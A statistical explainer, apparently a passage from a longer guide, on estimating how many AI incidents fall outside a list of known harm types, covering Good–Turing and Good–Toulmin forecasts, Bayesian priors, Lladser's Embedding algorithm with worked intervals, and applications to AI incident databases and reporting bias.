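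I. J. Good and George Toulmin published a solution in 1956. With r = m/n, and N₃ for the number of kinds seen three times, the forecast is

rN₁ − r²N₂ + r³N₃ − …

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) gives a short derivation. If a kind occurs an average of λ times per record, the chance that it is absent from the first record but appears in the next m incidents is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−rλ)). Expanding the bracket gives e^(−λ)(rλ − r²λ²/2 + r³λ³/6 − …). Apart from the powers of r and the signs, these terms are the chances that the kind appears once, twice or three times in the first record. N₁, N₂ and N₃ estimate the sums of these chances over all kinds.

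For the next 100 incidents in the example, r is 1/4 and the first two terms give 8/4 − 5/16, or about 1.7 new kinds. Each kind seen three times adds only 1/64 to the estimate.

This forecast had no well-founded prediction interval until Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, supplied one for cases where m is no larger than n. The estimated variance is the forecast plus r²N₁ + r⁴N₂ and so on, which here is 1.69 + 0.50 + 0.02 = 2.21. Its square root is 1.49, so the 95% interval is 1.7 plus or minus 2.9, and the team should expect between zero and four new kinds. This range is rough, because Eriksson's proof applies in the limit as the variance becomes large, and 2.21 is small.

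Eriksson also shows that, for m up to n, the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Toulmin forecast is at most twice the lowest that any method could achieve. For larger m, the powers of r dominate the forecast. In a forecast for the next 1,200 incidents, r is 3, and a kind seen five times adds 243 to the total. One more incident of that kind would make it subtract 729 instead. Chatterjee and colleagues trace the problem to this sensitivity. Removing one incident barely changes the Good–Turing estimate but can completely change a long Good–Toulmin forecast.

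For these longer forecasts, Eriksson proposes different weights, chosen to limit the worst-case error. In simulations that used about 1,000 observations to forecast the next 5,000, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time for seven of eight test populations, but only 78% of the time for the eighth, which had 5,000 equally common species.

Eriksson also considers observations that contain several species, much as one AI incident can involve several harms. The Good–Toulmin forecast still works, but it has no satisfactory interval when the species tend to occur together. This is another reason to assign each incident a single kind.

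### Assuming a shape for the tail

Bayesian methods offer narrower ranges in return for stronger assumptions. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible populations, and updates it with the record. Contardi, Dolera and Favaro (2025), in *Gaussian credible intervals in Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen*, use the Pitman–Yor prior, which has two adjustable numbers, α and θ. The first, α, lies between 0 and 1 and controls the tail: the higher it is, the more of the population consists of rare kinds. If the record contains K kinds, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is

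(θ + αK)/(θ + n).

With 40 kinds, α = 0.2 and θ = 0, this is 8/400, the same 2% as before. The model also gives a probability distribution for the unseen share, with 95% probability between about 0.9% and 3.6%. This range is narrower than Esty's and does not reach zero.

The extra precision comes from treating α and θ as known. If α were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the estimate would be 3%. Contardi and colleagues reasonably fit both numbers to the data, but a range that treats the fitted values as certain leaves out the uncertainty in fitting them. The 95% here is instead a probability given the prior, so it is only as reliable as the assumed tail.

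Contardi and colleagues derive a normal approximation that gives forecast ranges for the number of new kinds without lengthy simulation. It also covers the light-tailed case, α = 0, which an earlier approximation could not handle.

The choice of tail matters more for longer forecasts. The values above predict about 25 new kinds over the next 4,000 incidents and 61 over the next 40,000. Setting α = 0 and θ = 8.16 also gives an unseen share of 2% today, but predicts about 19 and 38 new kinds over the same periods. A record of 400 incidents with eight kinds seen once provides little evidence for choosing between the two models.

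## Computing the exact prediction interval

The estimates so far use the same incidents to list the kinds of harm and to judge what the list has missed. Lladser and colleagues instead make the list from earlier incidents, then go through later ones until a chosen number, r, are of kinds not on it. A long wait suggests a small unseen share. Under the urn model, the length of the wait gives a prediction interval for that share with exactly the stated probability.

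### The procedure

Lladser and colleagues call their method the Embedding algorithm. For a 95% interval, it has four steps.

1. Fix the kind list. Choose r, and look up two constants, a and b, that go with it.
2. Go through later incidents in order until r of them belong to kinds outside the list. Call the number of incidents examined k, counting the last one.
3. Simulate k random waiting times that average 1, and add them up. Call the total T.
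4. Report (r − 1)/T as the estimate of the unseen share, and the range from a/T to b/T as the interval.

In step 2, every incident of a kind not on the list counts towards r, including repeats of the same kind. For example, if the list has no shopping agents that spend a customer's savings, two such incidents count as two. Software manuals describe r as the number of "new colors" required, which a reader could take to mean r different kinds. Counting that way would mean waiting too long and underestimating the unseen share.

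The waiting times in step 3 follow an exponential distribution, which describes the wait for something that is equally likely to happen at any moment. The sum of k of them, T, has a Gamma distribution with shape k, so a spreadsheet or statistics package can generate it directly. T is usually close to k and does not depend on the dates of the real incidents.

The later incidents may already be recorded. An analyst can cut the list off at an earlier date and count the entries after that date, provided that none of those entries influenced the list.

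### A worked example

Suppose an analyst chooses r = 7, fixes a list of 40 kinds, and examines incidents over the following months. The seventh incident outside the list is the 350th examined, so k = 350. Three of the seven involve AI agents that spent money without permission, and each of the other four is the only one of its kind.

T would normally be a little above or below 350, but we use exactly 350 here to keep the arithmetic simple. The estimate is 6/350, or 1.7%. For r = 7, suitable constants are a = 2.483 and b = 12.415, so the interval runs from 2.483/350 to 12.415/350, or about 0.7% to 3.5%. The analyst can expect between one in 141 and one in 28 incidents to fall outside the original list.

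The estimate is 6/T, even though seven incidents fell outside the list, because the count always stops on such an incident. Using 7/T would give an estimate about 17% too high on average.

For any given list, (r − 1)/T averages exactly U, the unseen share, but the Good–Turing estimate does not. For the urn with four equally common colours, estimates from the Embedding algorithm average 25% after a list of three colours and 75% after a list of one, which are the true unseen shares.

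An insurer may care more about the size of an error relative to U. For this purpose, Lladser and colleagues give a second estimate, whose logarithm equals log U on average. With r = 7, it uses about 6.5 in place of 6, and the answer in the example becomes 1.9%.

### Why the probability is exactly 95%

The simulated waiting times can be read as the gaps between successive later incidents. They average 1, and T is the time at which the kth later incident arrives.

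We now delete every incident whose kind is on the list, which statisticians call *thinning*. Regardless of what came before, the chance that an incident arrives in a very short time d is about d, and the chance that its kind is not on the list is U. The chance that an incident not on the list arrives in that time is therefore about U × d, regardless of what came before. So the remaining incidents also have exponential gaps, but these average 1/U instead of 1. If U is 2%, they average 50.

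T is the sum of r of these longer gaps. Multiplying each gap by U brings its average back to 1, so U × T has a Gamma distribution with shape r. The analyst knows r, so this distribution has no unknown quantity in it. For r = 7, 95% of it lies between 2.483 and 12.415:

P(2.483 ≤ U × T ≤ 12.415) = 95%.

Dividing through by T gives

P(2.483/T ≤ U ≤ 12.415/T) = 95%,

which is the interval in step 4.

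The simulated clock is needed, even though k is already a waiting time, because the variance of U × k differs between urns. That variance is r(1 − U), which is close to r when new kinds are rare but only half of r when U is 50%. The simulated gaps add rU, bringing the variance to r for every urn.

Lladser and colleagues derive the clock by imagining a second urn that holds a single black ball. Someone draws a ball every thousandth of a second, from the real urn with probability one in a thousand and otherwise from the black one. Even the most common real colour is then rare among the draws, and real balls appear about once a second, with gaps that are nearly exponentially distributed. As the draws become more frequent and real balls make up a smaller share of them, the distribution becomes exactly exponential in the limit, and the black balls can be ignored. Lladser and colleagues contrast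 this with earlier work by Mao and Lindsay, who assumed that the real observation times follow this kind of random pattern and whose result holds only as the number of colours grows without limit.

### Choosing the two ends

Many pairs of constants enclose 95% of the same Gamma distribution. They differ in how they split the remaining 5% between the two tails. The table gives four such pairs for r = 7 and T = 350.

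| Choice | a | b | Interval | Chance that U is below it | Chance that U is above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end five times the lower, lower pair | 2.483 | 12.415 | 0.71% to 3.55% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Upper end five times the lower, higher pair | 3.228 | 16.140 | 0.92% to 4.61% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Equal risk at each end | 2.814 | 13.059 | 0.80% to 3.73% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Upper end only | 0 | 11.842 | 0% to 3.38% | 0% | 5% |

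The first row is the interval from the worked example. An insurer worried about underpricing might prefer the second row, because the true share exceeds its upper limit only about once in 270 uses. A safety team that only needs an upper limit on the unseen share can use the last row.

All four intervals have a probability of exactly 95%, but only if the analyst chooses the row before starting, rather than computing all four and publishing the most convenient. If b/T exceeds 100%, the analyst can cut the interval off at 100% without affecting its probability.

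### How long to wait

For a given confidence level and pair of constants, the ratio between the interval's two ends is b/a whatever the data, so the analyst knows the relative precision before starting. Lladser and colleagues calculated the smallest r that achieves various ratios at 95% confidence. The average wait is r/U incidents, which gives the last two columns below.

| Upper end ÷ lower end | r | a | b | Average wait if U = 1% | Average wait if U = 5% |
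|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.806 | 8.060 | 400 | 80 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.483 | 12.415 | 700 | 140 |
| 3 | 14 | 7.172 | 21.516 | 1,400 | 280 |
| 1.5 | 94 | 75.908 | 113.862 | 9,400 | 1,880 |

The number of incidents needed rises quickly as the interval narrows. Going from a factor of 10 to a factor of 5 takes three more incidents outside the list, while going from 3 to 1.5 takes 80 more. A factor of 1.25 requires 309 incidents outside the list, which means collecting an average of 30,900 incidents in total when the unseen share is 1%. The point estimate improves just as slowly. The standard deviation of its relative error is 1/√(r − 2), which is 45% for r = 7 and 10% for r = 94.

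A team can plan how precise its estimate will be but not when it will have it, because the actual wait can differ a good deal from the average. With r = 7 and an unseen share of 1%, the seventh incident outside the list has a 95% chance of arriving between about the 280th and the 1,300th incident.

The wait never ends if the list is complete, which a closed list can be by construction. If kinds are so broad that only one incident in 5,000 falls outside the list, the average wait is 20,000 incidents even for r = 4.

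### What "exact" covers

Statisticians also use "exact" in a looser sense. The best-known exact interval for a proportion, the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the true value with at least the stated probability. It is "usually too conservative", according to JuliaStats' *Methods*, the documentation of a statistics package. The interval of Lladser and colleagues contains the unseen share with a probability of exactly 95% for every urn that satisfies the model.

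This probability applies to the list as it stood at the start of the count. In the worked example, the analyst finds five kinds that were not on the list. Adding them reduces the unseen share by an amount that depends on which kinds were missing.

Suppose the original unseen share was 2%. If it all came from a single kind, the seven incidents would all be of that kind, and adding it to the list would reduce the unseen share to zero. If the 2% was instead spread evenly over 1,000 kinds, adding seven of them would leave 1.986%. An interval of 0.7% to 3.5% contains the original unseen share in both cases. For the enlarged list, its lower end is too high in the first case but still correct in the second, and we cannot always tell from the seven incidents which case is closer to the truth.

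The upper end remains valid because adding kinds to the list can only reduce the unseen share. For the enlarged list, an analyst can use the last row of the table of constants and report that the share is at most 3.4%, with a probability of at least 95%. To get a new lower end, the analyst would need to count again using the enlarged list.

Lladser and colleagues designed the algorithm to be run repeatedly, so it returns the enlarged list as the starting point for the next run. Each run uses only the incidents that arrive during it, and an unlucky result does not carry over to the next. Robbins's estimate, by contrast, uses every incident collected so far. In simulations by Lladser and colleagues, when Robbins's estimate was far off, it was usually still off by a similar amount 100 draws later.

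The proof assumes a fixed list, but the list doesn't have to come from a database. A regulator could take a draft list of reportable harms and count incidents until seven fall outside it. The interval would then apply to the share of incidents that the draft list would miss.

### Why the number of incidents has to vary

Lladser and colleagues proved that the more convenient method, putting a fixed number of incidents into a formula, cannot be right on average for every possible list unless all kinds are equally common and the analyst knows how many kinds there are.

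To see why, suppose that all six draws from the urn of 100 balls come out the same colour. The unseen share is 50% if that colour is red and 70% if it is blue. An analyst who knows nothing about the urn has no reason to treat red differently from blue, so the formula gives the same answer for both and must be wrong for at least one. The error cannot average out, because six draws of that colour are the only record that produces a list containing it alone. The formula could be right every time only if all the colours were equally common.

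Letting the number of later incidents vary removes this obstacle. The estimate then doesn't even need the simulated clock, since (r − 1)/(k − 1) also averages exactly U. In the example this is 6/349, again 1.7%. The interval still needs the clock, because if U were 100%, k would always equal r, and a range computed from k alone would contain U either always or never, rather than exactly 95% of the time.

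For small unseen shares, the clock makes little difference. In the example, a range computed from k alone, with a probability of at least 95%, runs from 0.8% to 3.7%, almost the same as the equal-risk interval in the table. With the clock, two analysts with the same incidents will also get slightly different answers. When k is 350, 95% of simulated totals lie between 314 and 388, and the upper end of the interval falls from 4.0% to 3.2% across that range. An analyst could also keep simulating until the result looked good. Choosing the random seed in advance and publishing it prevents this.

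Waiting also avoids the impossibility theorem of Mossel and Ohannessian, which concerns methods that estimate the unseen share from the same n incidents that produced the kind list. The Embedding algorithm keeps collecting incidents after the list is fixed, and collects more when the unseen share is smaller. With r = 94, the relative error has a standard deviation of about 10% in every population. In the earlier pair of populations, with unseen shares of 1.75% and 1.25%, the average wait would be about 5,400 and 7,500 incidents respectively. However, the wait needed for this accuracy can be arbitrarily long.

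### When the incidents run out

A real archive is finite, and if the analyst reaches its end before finding r incidents outside the list, the algorithm gives no result. The analyst therefore gets a result only when such incidents happen to turn up quickly, which makes the unseen share look large.

Lladser and colleagues showed that an interval with only an upper end still has at least its stated probability whenever the algorithm produces a result. They also showed that for intervals with a lower end, the stated probability is approximately right if the algorithm was very likely to finish, but can be very inaccurate otherwise.

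For instance, an analyst might have only 350 later incidents and no way to get more. If the true unseen share is 1% and r is 7, the count will reach r only about 6% of the time. When it does, the 95% interval contains the true share only about 79% of the time, and whenever it misses, the whole interval is too high. If the unseen share is 5%, the count almost always reaches r, and the interval contains the true share very close to 95% of the time.

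A smaller r is more likely to be reached, but the analyst has to choose it without looking at the later incidents. Lowering r from 7 to 4 because only five incidents turned up would bring back the same bias towards quick arrivals.

### Tests on microbes

Lladser and colleagues tested the method on simulated urns. One had the same proportions as the microbes in a sample from a human gut. Another had proportions that decreased exponentially, so that even heavy sampling would not exhaust its rare species. They knew the composition of both, so they could compare each prediction with the true unseen share. The point predictions were accurate on a logarithmic scale, and the intervals contained the true share with high probability. On the same urns, the ratio between the ends of Esty's intervals sometimes varied by several orders of magnitude.

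In a second group of tests, Lladser and colleagues used randomly ordered data from a human hand. The true unseen share of a real hand is unknown, so they built nine urns to cover a range of possibilities. Each urn mixed the observed species with invented rare ones. The urns differed in the number of rare species and the share of the urn those species made up, assuming that the original estimate could be wrong by up to a factor of ten. The predictions were very accurate for all nine urns. Similar tests with the gut data had much the same result, with the true share almost always inside the predicted bounds.

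Every sample in these tests was drawn at random from fixed proportions, as from an urn. The tests confirm that the method works as the theorems predict on such data, but they provide no evidence about how it works on other data.

Two free biology packages include the method. One of them, QIIME, has a script called *conditional_uncovered_probability.py* that calculates the estimate and the interval separately, so the estimate can fall outside the interval. The script's default settings are also a poor choice for incident data. They require r = 25 incidents outside the list but give an interval whose upper end is ten times the lower. The lower end is then simply a tenth of the one-sided upper limit. The same 25 incidents could support an interval whose upper end is about 2.2 times the lower.

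In scikit-bio, *skbio.diversity.alpha.lladser_ci* lets the user set the ratio and the random seed, and also offers the one-sided intervals. Its input is a count for each kind, which omits the order in which incidents arrived. The companion function for the estimate, *skbio.diversity.alpha.lladser_pe*, may return no value, or a value of 100% or more if the list covers too little. An analyst with a dated list of incidents can avoid these problems by carrying out the four steps in a spreadsheet.

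### A simpler method for a fixed batch

In an older method, we fix the list of kinds as before, choose a number m of later incidents, and count how many, x, fall outside the list. Under the urn model, each one does so with probability U, independently of the rest. Estimating U is therefore the same problem as estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, and any interval for a proportion will work.

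With m = 350 and x = 7, the estimate is 7/350, or 2%, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.8% to 4.1%. The data look the same as in the worked example, where the estimate is 1.7%. The estimates differ because this count would have stopped at 350 incidents whatever the last one was.

This method also gives an answer when nothing new turns up. If the unseen share is U, the chance that m incidents all belong to listed kinds is (1 − U)^m. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

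upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or roughly 3/m.

The approximation is known as the *rule of three*. Medical researchers use it for side effects that have not yet appeared. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the 95% upper limit for its frequency is about 1 in 500. The exact formula appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, which deals with trials of very few patients and the large uncertainty that remains in them. After 10 incidents without a new type of harm, the upper limit is 26%. After 350 it is 0.85%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

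The Embedding algorithm with r = 1 gives almost the same figure. If the first incident outside the list arrives at time T, the one-sided upper limit is 2.996/T. But an analyst who has seen 350 incidents, all on the list, can't compute this limit yet, while the fixed batch already gives one.

With a fixed batch, the interval's precision depends on luck. If only one of the 350 incidents is new, the interval runs from 0.007% to 1.6%, and its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end. The interval is also wider than it needs to be. When the true share is 1%, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 350 incidents contains that share about 99% of the time.

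A regulator with an annual report to publish will probably find the fixed batch more practical, since it gives an answer on a known date. The Embedding algorithm is better for someone who needs the lower end of the interval to have a known quality and can wait for the seventh unlisted harm to arrive, such as an insurer deciding whether the risk of unlisted harms is large enough to charge for.

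## Applying the interval to AI incident records

To run the procedure on real incidents, an analyst needs a dated list of incidents, each with one harm label from a scheme that allows new labels. Searches of the preprint literature found no paper that applies this procedure, or any other unseen-species method, to AI incidents. The nearest match, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), uses Good–Turing estimation to work out how often a machine-learning system will encounter conditions that its data barely cover, but it does not deal with harms.

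### What the public records offer

The incident numbers in the AI Incident Database (AIID) give a rough order of entry, which can serve as the order of events. The database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a list of every incident, a view of all classifications and a download of the whole database.

The existing labels are an obstacle to applying the interval because none of the three schemes in use, according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, is a growing list of harms. The CSET and MIT AI Risk Repository schemes have fixed or nearly fixed sets of categories, and the GMF sorts incidents by technical cause.

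The published GMF counts would not help much, because the AI Incident Database shows only the five most common labels in each field, and the estimate depends on the rarest. One field, "Potential AI Goal", is used so little that its rare labels are visible. It has three labels (code generation, voice generation and image tagging), each with one incident. The Good–Turing estimate for that field is 3/3, or 100%, but this mostly reflects the small sample.

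The MIT labels are dated from 2015 to 2025, but incidents of new kinds would appear very slowly. The MIT AI Risk Repository found at most three incidents a year in its whole domain of socioeconomic and environmental harms. If an analyst froze a list of harm types that lacked only this domain, the seventh incident outside the list could not appear before the third year.

Two academic studies publish a count for every label at some level of detail, but only as totals for the whole collection, without the order of arrival. These totals are enough for the Good–Turing estimate but not for the exact interval, which uses a waiting time that can only be counted when the order is known.

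### 499 incidents involving generative AI

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the generative AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, a similar hand-edited collection, and removed duplicates. Two of the researchers labelled all 499 incidents by hand, assigning up to two harms to each. Where a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. For example, when an owner had a dog put down on a chatbot's advice, they assumed that the dog should have lived.

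They applied 802 labels in all. Their text mentions 41 different harms, but their chart shows 48, and the counts below follow the chart.

| Times a label appears | Number of labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Addiction, job loss, self-harm |
| 2 | 3 | Bodily injury |
| 3 or 4 | 8 | Economic manipulation, cheating or plagiarism |
| 5 to 12 | 12 | Loss of life, cyberattacks |
| 13 or more | 13 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |

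Twelve labels appear once, but an incident can have more than one label, so this count could be divided by the number of labels or the number of incidents. Dividing by the 802 labels assigned gives 1.5%, the chance that the next *label* is new. Dividing by the 499 incidents gives 2.4%, the average number of new labels in the next *incident*. The second figure is closer to the unseen share, though it can be slightly too high. If "pollution" and "excessive energy consumption" both came from one incident, only 11 incidents would have a label found in no other incident, and the estimate would be 2.2%.

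Esty's approximate 95% interval around the 2.4% runs from 0.8% to 4.1%. At the lower end, a new type of harm appears about once in 130 incidents, and at the upper end about once in 25. These rates are rough because they treat each incident as a single draw.

Li and colleagues also grouped the harms into 12 broad categories and the causes of the incidents into 14 failure modes. None of these categories or failure modes appears exactly once, so both estimates of the unseen share are zero. The estimate from the same 499 incidents is therefore either 2.4% or zero, depending on how finely the analyst classifies them.

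#### Testing a list taken from the literature

The study also contains something close to a fixed batch. Li and colleagues began with a list of harms that combined two earlier taxonomies, then looked for incidents that did not fit. They found one harm that they had not found in their literature review. They called it "overburdening ecosystems", meaning that AI-generated material floods a place meant for human work. For example, several magazines closed their online submissions after an influx of machine-written stories. The label applies to 26 incidents.

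If we use the harm types in the literature as the list, 26 of the 499 incidents (5.2%) fell outside it, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 3.4% to 7.5%. This is higher than the Good–Turing estimate of 2.4% because that estimate is for the list of harm types found in the 499 incidents, which includes the flooding of magazines, a harm missing from the literature.

The 5.2% figure is the more useful of the two for a regulator, who will probably start with a list from the literature. But it breaks one of the rules for a fixed batch, because one earlier taxonomy had been tested on publicly reported incidents. If some of those incidents were among the 499, they may have helped shape the list, and the true figure would be higher. The interval is also too narrow, because all 26 incidents are of one kind and reports of magazines closing their submissions probably came in a burst.

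#### A constructed sequence

Shuffling the labels shows what the exact interval might look like. *The sequence in this example is constructed and does not show the order in which anything happened.*

If we put the 802 labels in random order and freeze the list after the first 401, a label that appears once has a one in two chance of falling in the second half, one that appears twice has about a one in four chance of falling there both times, and so on. Adding these chances, we expect about ten of the later 401 labels to be outside the list. If those ten are evenly spaced, the seventh is about the 255th label examined. With r = 7, k = 255 and, for simplicity, a simulated total T of 255, the estimate is 6/255, or 2.4%, and the interval runs from 1.0% to 4.9%.

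In the second half, the actual share outside the list is 10/401, or 2.5%, which falls within the interval. This is not evidence that the method works on AI incidents, because shuffling gives both halves the same proportions on average, a condition that real incidents might violate. Lladser and colleagues' tests on randomly ordered microbes had the same limitation.

### 1,331 incidents involving children

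*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Most (1,143) came from the OECD monitor, with 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Each incident has at most one "internal" harm, to the child, and at most one "external" harm, to a wider group. An analyst who uses only the internal harms or only the external harms has a single kind per incident, as the urn model requires.

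There are 11 internal categories. The largest are harm to representation, dignity and social identity, with 475 incidents, and psychological harm, with 409. The smallest are human rights, with two, and reputational harm, with one. Jiao and colleagues could not assign an internal category to 112 incidents, which leaves 1,219. Because only one category has a single incident, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is 1/1,219, or 0.08%.

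The table sets this beside the other estimates. Where few labels are rare, it uses the Poisson interval that Chang and colleagues recommend.

| Record and level of detail | Incidents | Kinds seen once | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 48 harms | 499 | 12 | 2.4% | 0.8% to 4.1% |
| Li and colleagues, 12 harm categories | 499 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.7% |
| Li and colleagues, 14 failure modes | 499 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.7% |
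| Jiao and colleagues, 11 internal categories | 1,219 | 1 | 0.08% | 0.002% to 0.46% |
| Jiao and colleagues, 11 external categories | 1,329 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.3% |

The 0.08% estimate depends on a single incident. If a coder had filed the one reputational case under psychological harm, the estimate would be zero. If a coder had instead moved one of the two human rights cases to a larger category, the estimate would double, because two categories would then have one incident each. Such changes are quite possible. When two coders independently labelled 150 of the incidents, their agreement on harm categories was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions.

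Jiao and colleagues divide their categories into finer harm types. Fourteen of the internal types and 24 of the external ones have no incidents, so they do not appear on a kind list. But a type with no incidents is not necessarily a rare harm. "Impersonation" is one of the 14, yet the incidents include a chatbot that imitated a teenager who had recently died. Jiao and colleagues give that case as an example of harm to dignity, so the type may be empty only because two labels overlap.

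The study's workbook is public and gives a full date for incidents from the OECD, but usually just a year for the rest. An analyst could freeze the list at the end of a year, but the 11 categories are too broad to make this worthwhile. If the 1,219 incidents were in random order and the analyst froze the list halfway through, only about one later incident would fall outside the list on average, and the analyst would almost never reach even r = 4. The analyst would have to use the finer types and order incidents by when they happened, because the dates are not dates of entry.

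### How many incidents the AIID adds in a year

The AIID could in principle support a test on incidents in their real order, but it is small. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, after fewer than 100 a year until 2022. *Responsible AI* (2025) put the 2024 total 56.4% above that for 2023, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023.

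The next table uses these totals to show how far an analyst would get by the end of 2025 after freezing the list at three dates.

| List frozen at the end of | Later incidents | Average number outside the list if U = 1% | Chance of reaching r = 7 if U = 1% | Chance of reaching r = 7 if U = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 744 | 7.4 | 61% | 99% |
| 2023 | 595 | 6.0 | 39% | 95% |
| 2024 | 362 | 3.6 | 7% | 59% |

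If the unseen share is 1%, the average wait for r = 7 is 700 incidents. That is about half of the 1,366 incidents the AIID held in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An analyst who froze the list at the end of 2022 would, on average, need nearly all the later incidents to compute the interval and have almost none left to test it. For an interval whose upper end is only 1.5 times its lower end, the average wait would be 9,400 incidents, or 26 years at the 2025 rate.

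The totals are also provisional. Stanford HAI notes that the counts for past years change as the database grows, so they cannot be fixed counts of what entered the database each year.

The OECD monitor adds incidents much faster. Its six-month average was 326 incidents a month in early 2026, with a peak of 435 in January, so it would collect 700 in a little over two months. But duplicate entries inflate that count, and somebody would have to remove them and label the harm in the remaining entries in useful detail.

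### What a test against later years could show

To check an interval from the AIID, an analyst can keep the same list of harm types and see whether the share of the following year's incidents whose harm type is not on the list falls within the interval.

This test is slightly too strict, because the following year's share also varies by chance. In the earlier worked example, 7 of 350 incidents were outside the list, which gave an interval of 0.7% to 3.5%. If the following year has 362 incidents, that interval corresponds to between about 3 and 13 outside the list. Under the urn model, allowing for chance in both periods widens the range to between 1 and 16, and only a count outside that range would be a miss.

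A range this wide can easily contain the following year's count even if the unseen share has changed. If the share doubled from 2% to 4% between the two periods, the following year would average about 14 incidents outside the list, and the test would detect the change less than a third of the time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the analyst needs about 23 incidents outside the list in the first period and would then expect 46 in the second. If the unseen share starts at 2%, this requires roughly 1,150 incidents in each period, or 2,300 in total, which is more than the AIID contains. If the share starts at 1%, the analyst needs twice as many incidents in each period.

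Repeating the test with other cut-off dates is of limited help. If the interval contained the true share only 80% of the time instead of the stated 95%, five tests in a row would still all succeed about a third of the time, and it would take 14 straight successes to bring that chance below 5%. The tests would also need to use separate incidents. If the analyst freezes the list at the end of 2022, 2023 and 2024 in turn, the incidents of 2025 appear in all three tests, and one unusual year can make them all fail or all succeed.

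A miss is more informative than a hit, though a 95% interval should miss the true share once in 20 uses even when its assumptions hold. A miss by a wide margin suggests that the later incidents, as labelled, did not come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. The reason may be a change in what gets reported, in which AI systems people use, or in how the labellers work, and the miss alone does not show which. A run of hits does not rule out a steady reporting bias, because if the database never records a certain kind of harm, that harm will be missing from both periods and the test will still pass.

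The published counts allow one crude comparison between collections, using the 48 harms in Li and colleagues' chart as the list of known kinds and looking for incidents outside it in Jiao and colleagues' study. Two of that study's finer internal types, sexual exploitation (131 incidents) and health deterioration (66), match none of the 48 by name. Together they make up 16% of the study's 1,219 incidents, well above the 4.1% upper limit of Li and colleagues' interval. But "sexual exploitation" covers the distribution or sale of sexual images of children, which Li and colleagues might well have classified under their existing label "sexualization". Without that type, the share drops to 5.4%, which is still above the upper limit.

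We should expect the interval to miss here, because the second collection samples a different population of incidents. It covers only children, and it includes recommendation algorithms and robotaxis as well as generative AI. Li and colleagues found one case of addiction and one of self-harm in 499 incidents, whereas Jiao and colleagues counted 79 cases of addiction and 69 of self-harm in their psychological category alone.

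## What unequal reporting does to the interval

In the earlier worked example, seven of 350 incidents fell outside a list of 40 kinds, which gave an interval of 0.7% to 3.5%. The analyst counted only incidents in the database, so this is an interval for the reported unseen share. An insurer may also have to pay for incidents that no newspaper covered, and therefore needs the true unseen share. The two shares can differ widely when some kinds of harm are more likely than others to reach the database.

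### From the reported share to the true share

Let p(i) be the true proportion of incidents that belong to kind i, and s(i) its *reporting probability*, the chance that an incident of that kind, once it has happened, enters the database. A kind that makes up 5% of incidents and has a reporting probability of 2% supplies one entry for every 1,000 incidents that happen. In general, the proportion of entries that belong to kind i is

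q(i) = p(i)s(i) / Σ p(j)s(j),

where the sum covers every kind.

If each incident enters the database independently of the others, the entries are still independent draws from a population with fixed proportions, so the interval remains exact for the reported unseen share, V. But V is the sum of q(i) over the kinds outside the list, while the true unseen share, U, is the sum of p(i) over the same kinds.

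Getting from V to U takes two averages. Write s(listed) for the fraction of incidents of listed kinds that enter the database, and s(unlisted) for the same fraction among unlisted kinds. Out of N incidents, N(1 − U) are of listed kinds and produce N(1 − U) × s(listed) entries. The remaining N × U incidents produce N × U × s(unlisted) entries. Dividing the unlisted entries by the listed ones gives the reported *odds* of an unlisted kind, meaning the probability that an entry is unlisted divided by the probability that it is listed:

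V/(1 − V) = U/(1 − U) × s(unlisted)/s(listed).

Rearranging,

U/(1 − U) = V/(1 − V) × R, where R = s(listed)/s(unlisted).

So the true odds are the reported odds multiplied by R, the reporting ratio.

Suppose 100,000 incidents happen, of which 90,000 are of listed kinds and 10,000 are not. If one in 100 listed incidents enters the database but only one in 1,000 unlisted incidents does, the analyst sees 900 listed entries and 10 unlisted ones. The reported unseen share is 10/910, or 1.1%, although the true share is 10%. The ratio of the two reporting rates, R, is 10, and multiplying the reported odds of 10 to 900 by R gives the true odds of 1 to 9.

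The overall level of reporting cancels out of R, so a database that records only one incident in 1,000 still gives the right unseen share if it records all kinds of harm equally often. But a database that records half of all listed harms and only 5% of the others understates the unseen share by a factor of almost ten when that share is small.

### How far the interval stretches

The table applies different values of R to the interval from the worked example.

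| R | How often unlisted kinds reach the database, compared with listed ones | Range for the true unseen share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ten times as often | 0.07% to 0.37% |
| 0.5 | Twice as often | 0.36% to 1.8% |
| 1 | Equally often | 0.7% to 3.5% |
| 2 | Half as often | 1.4% to 6.9% |
| 10 | A tenth as often | 6.7% to 27% |

An analyst who believes only that R is between 0.1 and 10 has to report the table's full range, from about 0.07% to 27%. If R is within those limits, this range contains the true unseen share with at least 95% probability. But it is of little use to an insurer, because unlisted harms might make up one incident in 1,400 or more than one in four.

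More incidents would not narrow the range much. In terms of odds, the upper end is about 500 times the lower end. A factor of five comes from having found only seven incidents outside the list, and a factor of 100 comes from not knowing R. Finding 94 such incidents would reduce the first factor to about 1.5 but leave the second unchanged. An analyst who knew that the reported share was exactly 1.7% would still have to report a range of 0.17% to 15%.

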